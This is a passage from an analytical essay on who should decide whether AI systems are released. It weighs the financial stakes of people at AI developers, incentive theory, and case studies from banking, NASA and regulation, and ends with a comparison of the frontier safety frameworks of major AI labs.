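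Some pay differs by department. In August 2025, OpenAI gave one-off bonuses to members of its research and engineering teams, some worth several million dollars, according to Calcalist, which also cites the Wall Street Journal. If the company had listed its employees' financial interests that spring, the list would not have included these bonuses.

More is public about Anthropic, which had to file a registration statement before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. On 30 June, its outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than holders would have to pay to use them, and holders could already use about half of the options, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Divided equally among the 5,300 people who worked there in September, this would be about $18.5 million each. But the filing does not show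 how much each person holds, and former employees may hold some of the options.

The listing made these stakes easier to sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the co-founders up to 365.

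Senior people in research and policy can have as large a stake as the chief executive. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* lists about 242.9 million shares for Christopher Olah, who studies how AI models work internally, 242.3 million for Jack Clark, the former head of policy, and 240.6 million for chief executive Dario Amodei. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each of these three with about $4 billion from the shares. A founder may also care deeply about the causes the other 80% will fund.

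Shares give their holder a different threshold than a bonus does. An employee who owned 0.1% of the insurer would gain $300 from an early release and lose $10,000 from a failure, so her threshold would be 3%, the same as the company's. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, Anthropic gives a similar reason for paying its executives mostly in equity, saying it aligns their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Shares can be an improvement on a badly designed date bonus, but they still don't account for harm to outsiders.

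A company's shareholders would not bear most of the losses from a disaster. A share price cannot fall below zero, so shareholders lose no more from harm worth a hundred times the company's value than from harm that bankrupts it. Anthropic has told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An employee who can sell shares before a fault emerges can also avoid part of the loss.

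The timing of an award can give its recipient a stake in a particular event. In 2026, Anthropic gave its top executives share awards that depended partly on the registration statement for the listing taking effect. An incident or pause that delayed the listing would have delayed those awards too. The inventory should therefore record what triggers each payment as well as its size.

Some decision-makers own no shares in the developer. In February 2026, Fore reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owned no equity in it and had earned $76,001 in 2024. But he had large investments elsewhere, including in the nuclear fusion company Helion. An inventory should record whether the companies such people invest in buy from the developer, sell to it or would benefit from its growth. At Anthropic, financial stakes differ by role. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the chair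 of the trust that elects a majority of the board receives a fixed annual fee, while outside directors will receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock each year under a new policy.

Outside experts belong in the inventory if the company relies on their advice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Some are former employees who cannot quickly sell shares in a private company, and others own a small part of a developer through an index fund. The two cases need separate entries because one release will barely change the value of a fund that tracks hundreds of companies.

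The company as a whole can also be under financial pressure to release. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" and would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the money raised would strengthen this resolve. It could help, since a company with enough money to cover more than a year's obligations can afford to delay a release. But the later payments depend on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn, so the company has a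 financial stake in releasing even if the promise is sincere.

### Putting speed and care in one person's targets

The head of AI has too high a threshold partly because the insurer pays him for meeting a deadline but not for taking care. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why giving him targets for both often fails to fix this.

The two economists studied an employee who divides limited attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to pupils' scores on basic skills, the teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. An AI engineer with 40 hours left before a launch faces a similar choice. She can finish connecting the claims agent to the payment system or read claims that it refused in testing. Everyone will see on launch day whether the connection works,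 but nobody will know how carefully she read the claims.

An employer can encourage care by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. If the employer cannot measure care, only the second method is available. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a formula for the best reward in this case. Leaving aside an adjustment for risk and inaccurate measurement, which makes the reward smaller still, it is:

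best reward for speed = value of speed − (value of care × care lost for each unit of speed)

At $300,000 over three months, each day saved is worth about $3,300 to the insurer. Suppose each day saved takes half a day away from the engineer's checking, and a full day of checking is worth $8,000 to the company. The net value of saving a day is then $3,300 − $4,000, or −$700. The insurer should therefore pay nothing for speed, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure. In principle, the formula implies a penalty for finishing early, but an employee could avoid it by working slowly.

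Commercial construction contracts often reward finishing on time, but home remodeling contracts seldom do, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality, which gives builders less chance to sacrifice it for speed. They acknowledge that homeowners' frequent design changes, which would cancel any deadline, may also explain it. In the version of their model where unmeasured quality is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because any payment for speed would draw all the builder's attention away from quality. This result assumes that people will willingly do some work without extra pay.

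A company could still add a safety target to the head of AI's date bonus. But if the target is to complete 200 safety tests, he can choose 200 easy ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. A target of no serious failures would judge him by the outcome instead of by how carefully he worked, and a failure may occur long after the company has paid the date bonus.

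Lowering the head of AI's risk threshold by raising his penalty for failure soon becomes unrealistic. With a $60,000 bonus, he would have to lose $2 million after a failure for his threshold to match the company's 3%, and $10 million for it to match society's. Cutting the bonus to $12,000 would also bring his threshold down to 3%, without raising the penalty. On this arithmetic alone, smaller rewards for speed are more practical than bigger punishments for failure.

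Pivot Point Security similarly claims, from its consulting work, that when one role has to optimise for both speed and governance, governance almost always loses. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that joint targets can work if someone else can measure care, for example by testing the agent on claims that the head of AI has never seen. They can also work where the same effort serves both goals. Good automatic tests help engineers finish sooner and find more faults, so a reward for speed may encourage engineers to build them.

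Where neither condition holds, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The engineering lead could then keep a date bonus while the risk assessor received a flat salary. Their model assumes the employer can divide tasks freely, but they point out that a production worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. An engineer with a date bonus can still build carelessly and leave the assessor to find the faults. The model also omits any pressure the engineer might put on the assessor to write a favourable report.

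They also find that someone who owns an asset but gets little reward for what it produces may use it too cautiously, which resembles the reviewer's bias against release. They conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most for people whose main work is hard to measure. This suggests firm limits on a risk reviewer's paid work for suppliers and competitors.

The evidence for the theory comes from industries far from AI. Electronics companies, for example, were more likely to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents when they found individual sales hard to measure. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much less careful a bonus for meeting a deadline makes an AI team.

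### How an inventory goes wrong

An accurate inventory can still mislead, especially if it records bonuses but not reporting lines. Suppose the insurer's risk reviewer has no bonus, shares or targets linked to the launch. Her row in the inventory is almost empty, so she looks like the safest person to make the assessment. But she reports to the head of AI, who writes her appraisal, influences her promotion and loses $60,000 if she delays the release. She may fear his displeasure more than blame for a failure, which would bias her towards release.

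One solution is to copy each manager's stakes into the rows of everyone below them, continuing up the organisation to the first manager with no stake in the launch. A small company may have no such manager, in which case the reviewer will need a way to report to the board.

Recording only one year's pay causes a similar mistake. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had 14 million options from when he joined in 2024, most of which he could not yet exercise. The prospectus valued those he could not yet exercise at about $134 million at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express. Anyone looking only at his 2025 pay would conclude that he had little equity at stake, because he received $720,250 that year, almost all of it salary, and no new shares or options.

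Self-declaration also leaves gaps because people omit things they don't regard as a stake, such as a partner's shares or an application to work for the supplier. Payroll, share records and the organisation chart can catch only some of these omissions. The company should update the inventory before each major release and whenever it changes a bonus plan, since a form completed in January won't include a bonus announced in August.

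Employees who all hold shares in the company can still have different thresholds. A safety researcher with shares and no date bonus has roughly the company's own threshold, while a product lead with the same shares and a large date bonus has a much higher one. If the inventory has only a yes or no column for stakes, a company that pays everyone partly in shares will enter "yes" in every row. It may then wrongly conclude that all its staff are equally conflicted and that it makes no difference who does the assessment.

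## Dividing the work between roles

The insurer can use an inventory of stakes to identify who would gain from an early launch of its claims agent, but the person with the largest bonus may also be the only one who understands the software. Excluding him from every risk decision would waste his knowledge, and letting him make them all would leave nobody to question his judgement. The company still has to choose which jobs he may keep and who should take the others.

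### Five possible owners of the decision

Risk acceptance is the hardest job to assign because whoever does it needs knowledge, authority and some independence from the launch. The table compares five possible owners. It describes tendencies, so a particular team or committee may do better or worse.

| Owner | Knowledge | Stake | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building team | Knows the system best, but often not the customers | Large: launch date, bonus and pride in the work | Hours | Accepts its own tests as proof of safety |
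| An AI chief who both promotes and oversees AI | Knows the technology and the company's plans | Large: the company judges the chief on adoption | Days | Grants waivers, or classifies systems so that strict rules don't apply |
| A separate risk function | Knows how to assess risk, but often not this system | Little to gain from release, some blame to avoid | Weeks | Sees only what the builders send, or keeps asking for more tests |
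| A committee of department heads | Broad but shallow | Mixed: some members' departments gain from release | Weeks, depending on the next meeting | Nobody feels responsible for the decision |
| A board committee | Knows the company's total risk, but few technical details | Shares or fees, but little riding on one launch | Months | Approves a summary written by the people it should be checking |

None of the five does well in every column. The people who know most about a system usually gain most from releasing it, so when a company gives the decision to people with less to gain, they also tend to know less about the system.

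Committees are a popular compromise. In *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, Minard and Mellendorf (2026) repeat a complaint from a webinar with financial services leaders: "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." The two consultants, whose firm sells AI governance services, conclude that a company should not look for a single AI risk owner. They would make the business unit responsible for whether a use is appropriate, the technology team for testing and monitoring, the legal or compliance team for fairness reviews and impact assessments, and the risk team for tracking incidents.

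A company can follow both this advice and Schuett's advice that executives should not share final responsibility, although the two seem to conflict. Different people can do different jobs as long as one named person is responsible for each decision. At the insurer, engineers could supply the test results, the risk reviewer could estimate the probability of harm, and an executive with no launch bonus could accept or refuse the risk. A committee could question all of them without voting. Minard and Mellendorf also recommend settling in advance who can stop a system and under what conditions, because governance has no force unless someone can stop a launch, but it becomes an obstacle if everyone can.

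A board committee that meets four times a year is too slow to rule on every release, so it can do more by setting limits in advance. For example, it might require that any system able to cause more than $5 million of harm come to the board, and bar executives from waiving that rule.

### Why two advocates can find more than one impartial analyst

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, showed why paying one person to argue for a system and another to argue against it can cost a company less and yield more information than paying a single impartial analyst to gather the arguments on both sides. Their explanation doesn't depend on bias, only on the assumptions that searching for evidence takes effort and that the company can tie pay to the final decision but not to the effort, which it can't observe.

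Suppose the insurer is trying its claims agent on a tenth of its claims. It can extend the agent to all claims, withdraw it, or continue the trial. One investigation looks for evidence that the agent serves customers better than staff do, and another looks for evidence that it harms them. Each investigation takes enough effort that the investigator would need at least $1,000 to do it, and each has a 30% chance of finding solid evidence. If only the favourable evidence turns up, the insurer extends the agent. If only the unfavourable evidence turns up, it withdraws the agent. If it gets both or neither, it continues the trial.

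The insurer has to pay a single analyst when her evidence leads to a change, because she could do nothing and still earn a bonus for continuing the trial. The chance of a change is 30% if she does one investigation and 42% if she does both, which is the chance that exactly one of them succeeds (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second investigation adds only 12 percentage points because it may turn up evidence that cancels the first discovery and lose her the bonus. The bonus must therefore be at least $8,333 ($1,000 / 0.12) to justify the extra $1,000 of effort. Her expected pay is then $3,500 for effort worth $2,000.

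Two advocates cost less. One earns a bonus if the insurer extends the agent, and the other earns one if it withdraws the agent. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of 21% (0.3 × 0.7). A bonus of $4,762 is enough for each, so their expected pay is $1,000 each, or $2,000 in total. More generally, if an investigation costs *K* in effort and succeeds with probability *x*, the smallest bonuses that work are:

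single analyst: *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

each advocate: *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)]

The gap widens as investigations become more likely to succeed. At *x* = 50%, a second investigation adds nothing to the single analyst's chance of a bonus, so no bonus will motivate her to do it.

A company can often judge the quality of a report directly, which weakens the argument for paying people based on the decision. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the model to contracts that reward the information itself. It still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side.

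The model helps explain how a company can use a reviewer whose interests favour refusing every release. She would be too cautious as the sole judge, but as an advocate she has a reason to look for faults that the head of AI would rather not find. The decision then has to go to someone who shares neither person's interests.

Two advocates are much less useful if one has better access to the evidence. Suppose the head of AI still has a 30% chance of finding favourable evidence, but the reviewer has only a 5% chance of finding unfavourable evidence because she gets two days and no claims records. The insurer would then extend the agent 28.5% of the time and withdraw it 3.5% of the time, even though the agent would be no safer than before. If both had a 30% chance, each outcome would occur 21% of the time. Advocates may also hide evidence that hurts their cause, so the reviewer needs direct access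 to the system and its records.

### A trading unit that built its own risk model

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the largest positions the "London Whale". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the face value of the portfolio's contracts tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012.

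The bank limited each unit's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. In January 2012 the unit went over its VaR limit and helped push the whole bank over its own. Selling positions would have lowered the figure, but at a cost. The bank instead raised its own limit temporarily, and at the end of the month it adopted a new VaR model for the unit, which an analyst inside the unit had developed. The unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were no safer.

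JP Morgan's London whale unit had much to gain from a lower risk figure. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes attempts to give the traders more freedom and reduce the capital the bank had to hold against their positions. The traders kept adding to the portfolio, which lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

JPMorgan's internal task force later found that the model ran on spreadsheets, and that staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the change is two points and the average is five, so the relative change is 40%. Dividing by the sum, which is ten, gives 20% and makes the market look half as volatile as it is.

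People still disagree about how innocent this was. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank blamed a series of operational errors. The bank went back to its old model after the losses, and a post on the financial blog Naked Capitalism, *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), argued that the bank had known all along that the new model would let the unit take bigger risks. Even if the bank is right, the unit's stake in the result may have helped the error go unnoticed. People look harder for faults in results they dislike, as Kunda's caffeine experiments showed, and nobody in the unit had a reason to dislike this result.

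JPMorgan already had a separate group that reviewed models, and that group approved this one. According to the task force, the reviewers were under pressure to finish quickly, and they let the unit start using the model before it had made the fixes they required. Other warnings failed to stop the trades. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reports that the bank sent documents showing hundreds of breaches of its risk rules to its regulator, but that officials were concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One official later agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

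An AI team can lower its reported risk in the same way, without making anything safer. If the insurer's head of AI is allowed to choose how the company measures harm, he can count the customers who complain about a wrongful refusal instead of all wrongful refusals. That number will be smaller because many customers never complain. The company can guard against this by having the risk reviewer approve any change of measure and by reporting the old and new figures side by side for a few months.

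### A schedule manager who could waive technical requirements

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after its launch in January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

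NASA's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the shuttle. But foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which the board found usable images, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The manager of the shuttle programme was responsible for its schedule and budget, but also controlled the technical requirements and could grant waivers from them. Enforcing a requirement could delay a closely watched launch, while granting a waiver let it go ahead with a small, unseen increase in risk. By 2003, the programme had more than 3,000 waivers for its most critical parts, and over a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years.

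In October 2002, foam from a space shuttle's tank damaged part of a booster rocket. Managers asked for an explanation but let the deadline slip until after the flight of another shuttle, *Columbia*. NASA had committed to completing the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and a long investigation of the foam would have endangered that date.

While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried and failed three times to get images of the damaged wing. The chair of the team managing the mission was also due to help prepare a later launch, which a serious finding about foam could have delayed. The board found that managers expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was that it had to be proven safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe without the images.

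The board recommended that an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, take charge of the technical requirements and all waivers from them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The existing safety staff had little independence, even in a separate department, because the shuttle programme funded them.

Giving waiver decisions to engineers with no schedule to meet might not have saved *Columbia*. The accident investigation board also blamed years of tight budgets and a habit of treating past success as proof of safety. Those engineers, too, could have grown used to foam strikes after dozens of safe landings.

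### Comparing banks that did and did not separate the roles

The JPMorgan and NASA cases are well documented because they ended in failure. A Senate committee wrote 300 pages about JPMorgan, but it would have had little reason to investigate a bank whose traders built their own risk model and got it right. A fairer test would cover many decisions or organisations, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

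Berg (2015) came closest to such a test in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, a study of more than 75,000 home loan applications at a large European bank. Loan officers could approve some applications themselves, but needed a risk manager's approval if the bank's scoring put the applicant beyond a threshold. Applicants just beyond the threshold were almost the same as those just short of it, except that they needed the extra approval. The bank also moved the threshold during the study period, so Berg could compare similar applicants before and after the rule applied to them.

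Requiring a risk manager's approval reduced the default rate by more than half, based on a comparison of borrowers just beyond the threshold with those just short of it. This is much stronger evidence than a pair of disasters, because the threshold, not the bank's character, determined who got the extra check. The result also fits the "Advocates" model, with a loan officer looking for reasons to lend and a risk manager looking for reasons to refuse.

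The default rate does not count the good borrowers whom risk managers turned away, so on its own it can't show that the rule made the bank better off. Banks also have long experience of which borrowers default. An AI risk reviewer may be judging a kind of system that has never failed in public, and so may add less than a bank's risk manager does.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended, among other things, on whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the best paid, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better stock returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in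 one year also went with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would not be the reason it avoids them. Ellul and Yerramilli could not assign risk officers to banks at random, so their results support Berg's but are weaker evidence. Besides recording whether a bank has a risk officer, their score measures the officer's rank and pay, which Berg's study does not. A company whose AI risk reviewer ranks several levels below the head of AI should not expect the results of the highest-scoring banks.

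### Reviewing a decision that one has made

European data protection law sets a general test for which other jobs a reviewer may hold. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the employer may not tell the officer how to do this work or dismiss them for doing it. The officer may have other duties as long as these create no conflict of interests, which the regulation does not define.

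The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in the case of an employee identified as FC. He chaired the works council, which represents employees, at the German company X-FAB Dresden. In 2015, X-FAB and related companies also made him their data protection officer. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, and he sued. Two German courts ruled for him before the case reached the Federal Labour Court, which asked the CJEU when a second job creates a conflict.

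In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interest if their other duties involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data". The officer has to review those choices independently, which nobody can do for choices they made themselves. The court found no general ban on holding two jobs and left national courts to examine each case, including the organisation's structure and policies. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided in June 2023 that chairing the works council was incompatible with FC's role as data protection officer.

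The same test is useful for AI. If the insurer's risk reviewer helps decide which claims the agent may refuse and which customer records it reads, she will later review her own choices. She can avoid this problem and still warn the engineers that a record is unsuitable, as long as they make the decision. *Two hats, many clashes?*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, gives chief operating officers and chief technology officers as common examples of people with a conflicting second job.

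But the test is mainly about self-review. A reviewer who made none of the design choices could still receive a bonus for a March launch, so a company that borrows the test should add a separate rule about pay. If it protects reviewers from dismissal, it should still be able to remove one whose conflict prevents them from acting independently. The CJEU allowed countries to make data protection officers harder to dismiss, but not to stop an employer from removing an officer for that reason.

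### Effective challenge at US banks

US bank supervisors focus on whether a review can change the result. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the competence, incentive and influence to change the outcome. It said that validators should generally be people who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically. The guidance advised banks to judge independence by reviewers' actions and the results, as well as by separate reporting lines.

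JPMorgan changed its VaR model about nine months later. Its reviewers may have been competent, but they did not make the unit finish the fixes first, so they lacked the influence the guidance called for.

On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which still depends on expertise and enough standing to bring about changes. It replaces the incentives listed in SR 11-7 with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". It separately advises banks to define who is accountable for what, including where the teams that build and validate models have misaligned incentives.

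In the new text, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could easily misread this as permission to merge its builders and reviewers. JPMorgan's experience supports a narrower reading, that a separate department is no substitute for a rigorous review. Berg's results suggest that a rigorous review is less likely without separation, and JPMorgan's experience gives no reason to think otherwise.

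The guidance is also weaker in practice than its wording suggests. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank informs the people affected and considers limits on the model's use. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. A bank with a system like the insurer's claims agent must therefore choose its own controls. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such models.

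### Promoting AI while holding the power to waive its rules

The US government's chief AI officers promote AI and can also waive the rules for managing its risks, a combination of roles that would be questionable under the European court's test. Their powers come from the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

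The memorandum lets a chief AI officer waive a requirement only for a specific system, after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that applying the requirement would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. These limits add to the duty to publish each waiver.

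An agency must also assign someone who took no part in developing a high-impact system to review its impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment. But the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the project's success. Such officials know the work well but also have a strong reason to accept the risk. The reviewer can criticise the system but cannot block it, and the chief AI officer can waive the review.

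In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) describes the memorandum's waiver standard as broader and more permissive than its predecessor's. She also notes that some chief AI officers are career officials with technical knowledge and their own staff, while others fill the role temporarily or combine it with unrelated duties. Officers in the second group have less time to resist requests for waivers.

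Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to their high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found very few waivers after contacting 28 agencies. The Energy Department had one, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the department didn't classify the tool as high-impact.

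This is some evidence against the fear that officers who promote AI will waive its rules freely. But an agency doesn't need a waiver if it reclassifies a system as lower-impact. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant seldom decides anyone's rights. Under the memorandum, an official who decides that a system in a listed category is not high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer can overrule the decision. The main check on reclassification, as on waivers, is therefore an officer who also promotes AI. Anyone judging this arrangement should count reclassified systems as well as waivers.

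A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. The conditions of M-25-21 should therefore still apply to waivers of the safeguards it requires, but the department's additional bans appear to have less protection. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, objected that the officer can lift a ban with no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no expiry date.

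An agency could keep one chief AI officer for both promotion and compliance but give someone else the power to grant waivers. NASA's investigators recommended the same change for the shuttle. The officer could request a waiver and explain why it's needed, and a deputy head with no adoption target could grant or refuse it. An agency too small for that needs a compensating control, such as publishing waivers promptly, which lets outsiders question a waiver but doesn't stop it.

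### Reviewers who know less and take longer

The strongest practical objection to using separate reviewers is that they understand less than the builders and delay useful systems, and both are often true. A reviewer who doesn't understand the claims agent may miss its worst fault and spend a week on a harmless one. She may also come to depend on the builders' explanations and end up repeating their judgment instead of forming her own.

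The team that built the system can take part in the review even though someone else makes the decision. Its engineers can explain the system, run most of the tests and correct the reviewer's factual mistakes. The reviewer then chooses some tests herself, runs them on claims the team has not seen, and writes her own estimate. If she lacks technical skill, the company can lend her an engineer from a product team that gains nothing from the launch. Reviewers may also know things the builders don't. The insurer's complaints staff, for example, know better than its engineers what happens to a customer after a wrongful refusal.

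Each day of delay would cost the insurer about $3,300, so a two-week review of the claims agent would cost roughly $46,000. A failure would cost it $10 million, so the review pays for itself if it lowers the probability of failure by about half a percentage point. A reviewer would meet that threshold if, in one of every 200 systems like this one, she found a serious fault that the builders would have missed. If harm to outsiders is also counted, a reduction of a tenth of a point would be enough.

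Adding checks does not seem to make companies less profitable on average, although the evidence is limited. Schuett cites a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, in which those that followed first- and second-line practices more closely tended to perform better financially. This may be because successful companies have more money to spend on risk staff.

By the same arithmetic, some tools are not worth reviewing. Suppose the insurer also wants a tool that summarises internal meetings, each day of delay costs $500 in wasted time, and the worst plausible failure would cost $50,000. A two-week review would cost $7,000, so it would have to lower the probability of that failure by at least 14 percentage points to be worthwhile. The building team can approve the tool itself, provided someone outside the team agrees that it belongs in the low-risk category and checks again if the company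 starts using it for claims.

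## Who decides at the leading AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules that specifies which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. These rules cover models that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, so most of the people at risk are not customers. Because the developers write the rules themselves, a framework can set demanding tests and still leave the final decision to someone with a large stake in release.

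| Developer | Who assesses the risk | Who accepts it | Who can change the rules | Who can stop a release | To whom they report | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | Management, with the board committee informed | Chief executive; the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive to the company's board; committee to the nonprofit's board | Chief executive had no shares in February 2026 but large outside investments; the nonprofit owns part of the company |
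| Anthropic | Staff who write its Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive, officer and board; the Trust in special cases | Board, most of which the Trust elects | Founders hold shares worth billions |
| Google DeepMind | Model testers and specialist reviewers | Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | DeepMind's management | DeepMind builds the models that it approves |
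| Meta (2025) | Researchers for frontier models; product teams for many other launches | Senior managers | Meta's management | Senior managers | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg's fortune is mostly Meta shares |

Anthropic's entries for accepting risk and changing the rules follow its 2025 policy, and Meta's row describes arrangements from 2025.

### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and nonprofit

OpenAI's staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on whether its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads both and estimates the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 rule update, the group then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he designates can approve or reject this advice.

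OpenAI's risk assessors do not decide which risks to accept, but they work for the person who does. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which an OpenAI spokesperson said balance continuity with fresh perspectives, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Rotation makes it harder for a leader to grow too close to the product teams, but a leader who will need another job in the company next year has a reason not to offend the people who could offer one.

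The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees leadership's decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee's formal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions.

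Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, describes the concessions that affect release decisions. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit that used to control the whole business appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require more safeguards or halt a release.

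The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice. At other times, its requests for more data had the same effect. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than the wording of the agreements, but it doesn't show which models the committee delayed or whether the delays made them safer.

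The committee's independence is less certain. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The concessions require a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, but after ten months OpenAI had not named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The group wants tighter control of OpenAI, so it has a reason to stress such gaps, but the board seats are easy to check.

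The nonprofit also has a financial stake in releases. Its share of OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, and it plans to use that wealth for philanthropy, so a long delay could reduce the amount it can give. The directors' duty to consider only the mission gives them a legal reason to refuse a profitable release, but it is unlikely to remove the bias. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments were also told to be impartial, and their estimates still favoured their own side.

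### One developer with two rulebooks

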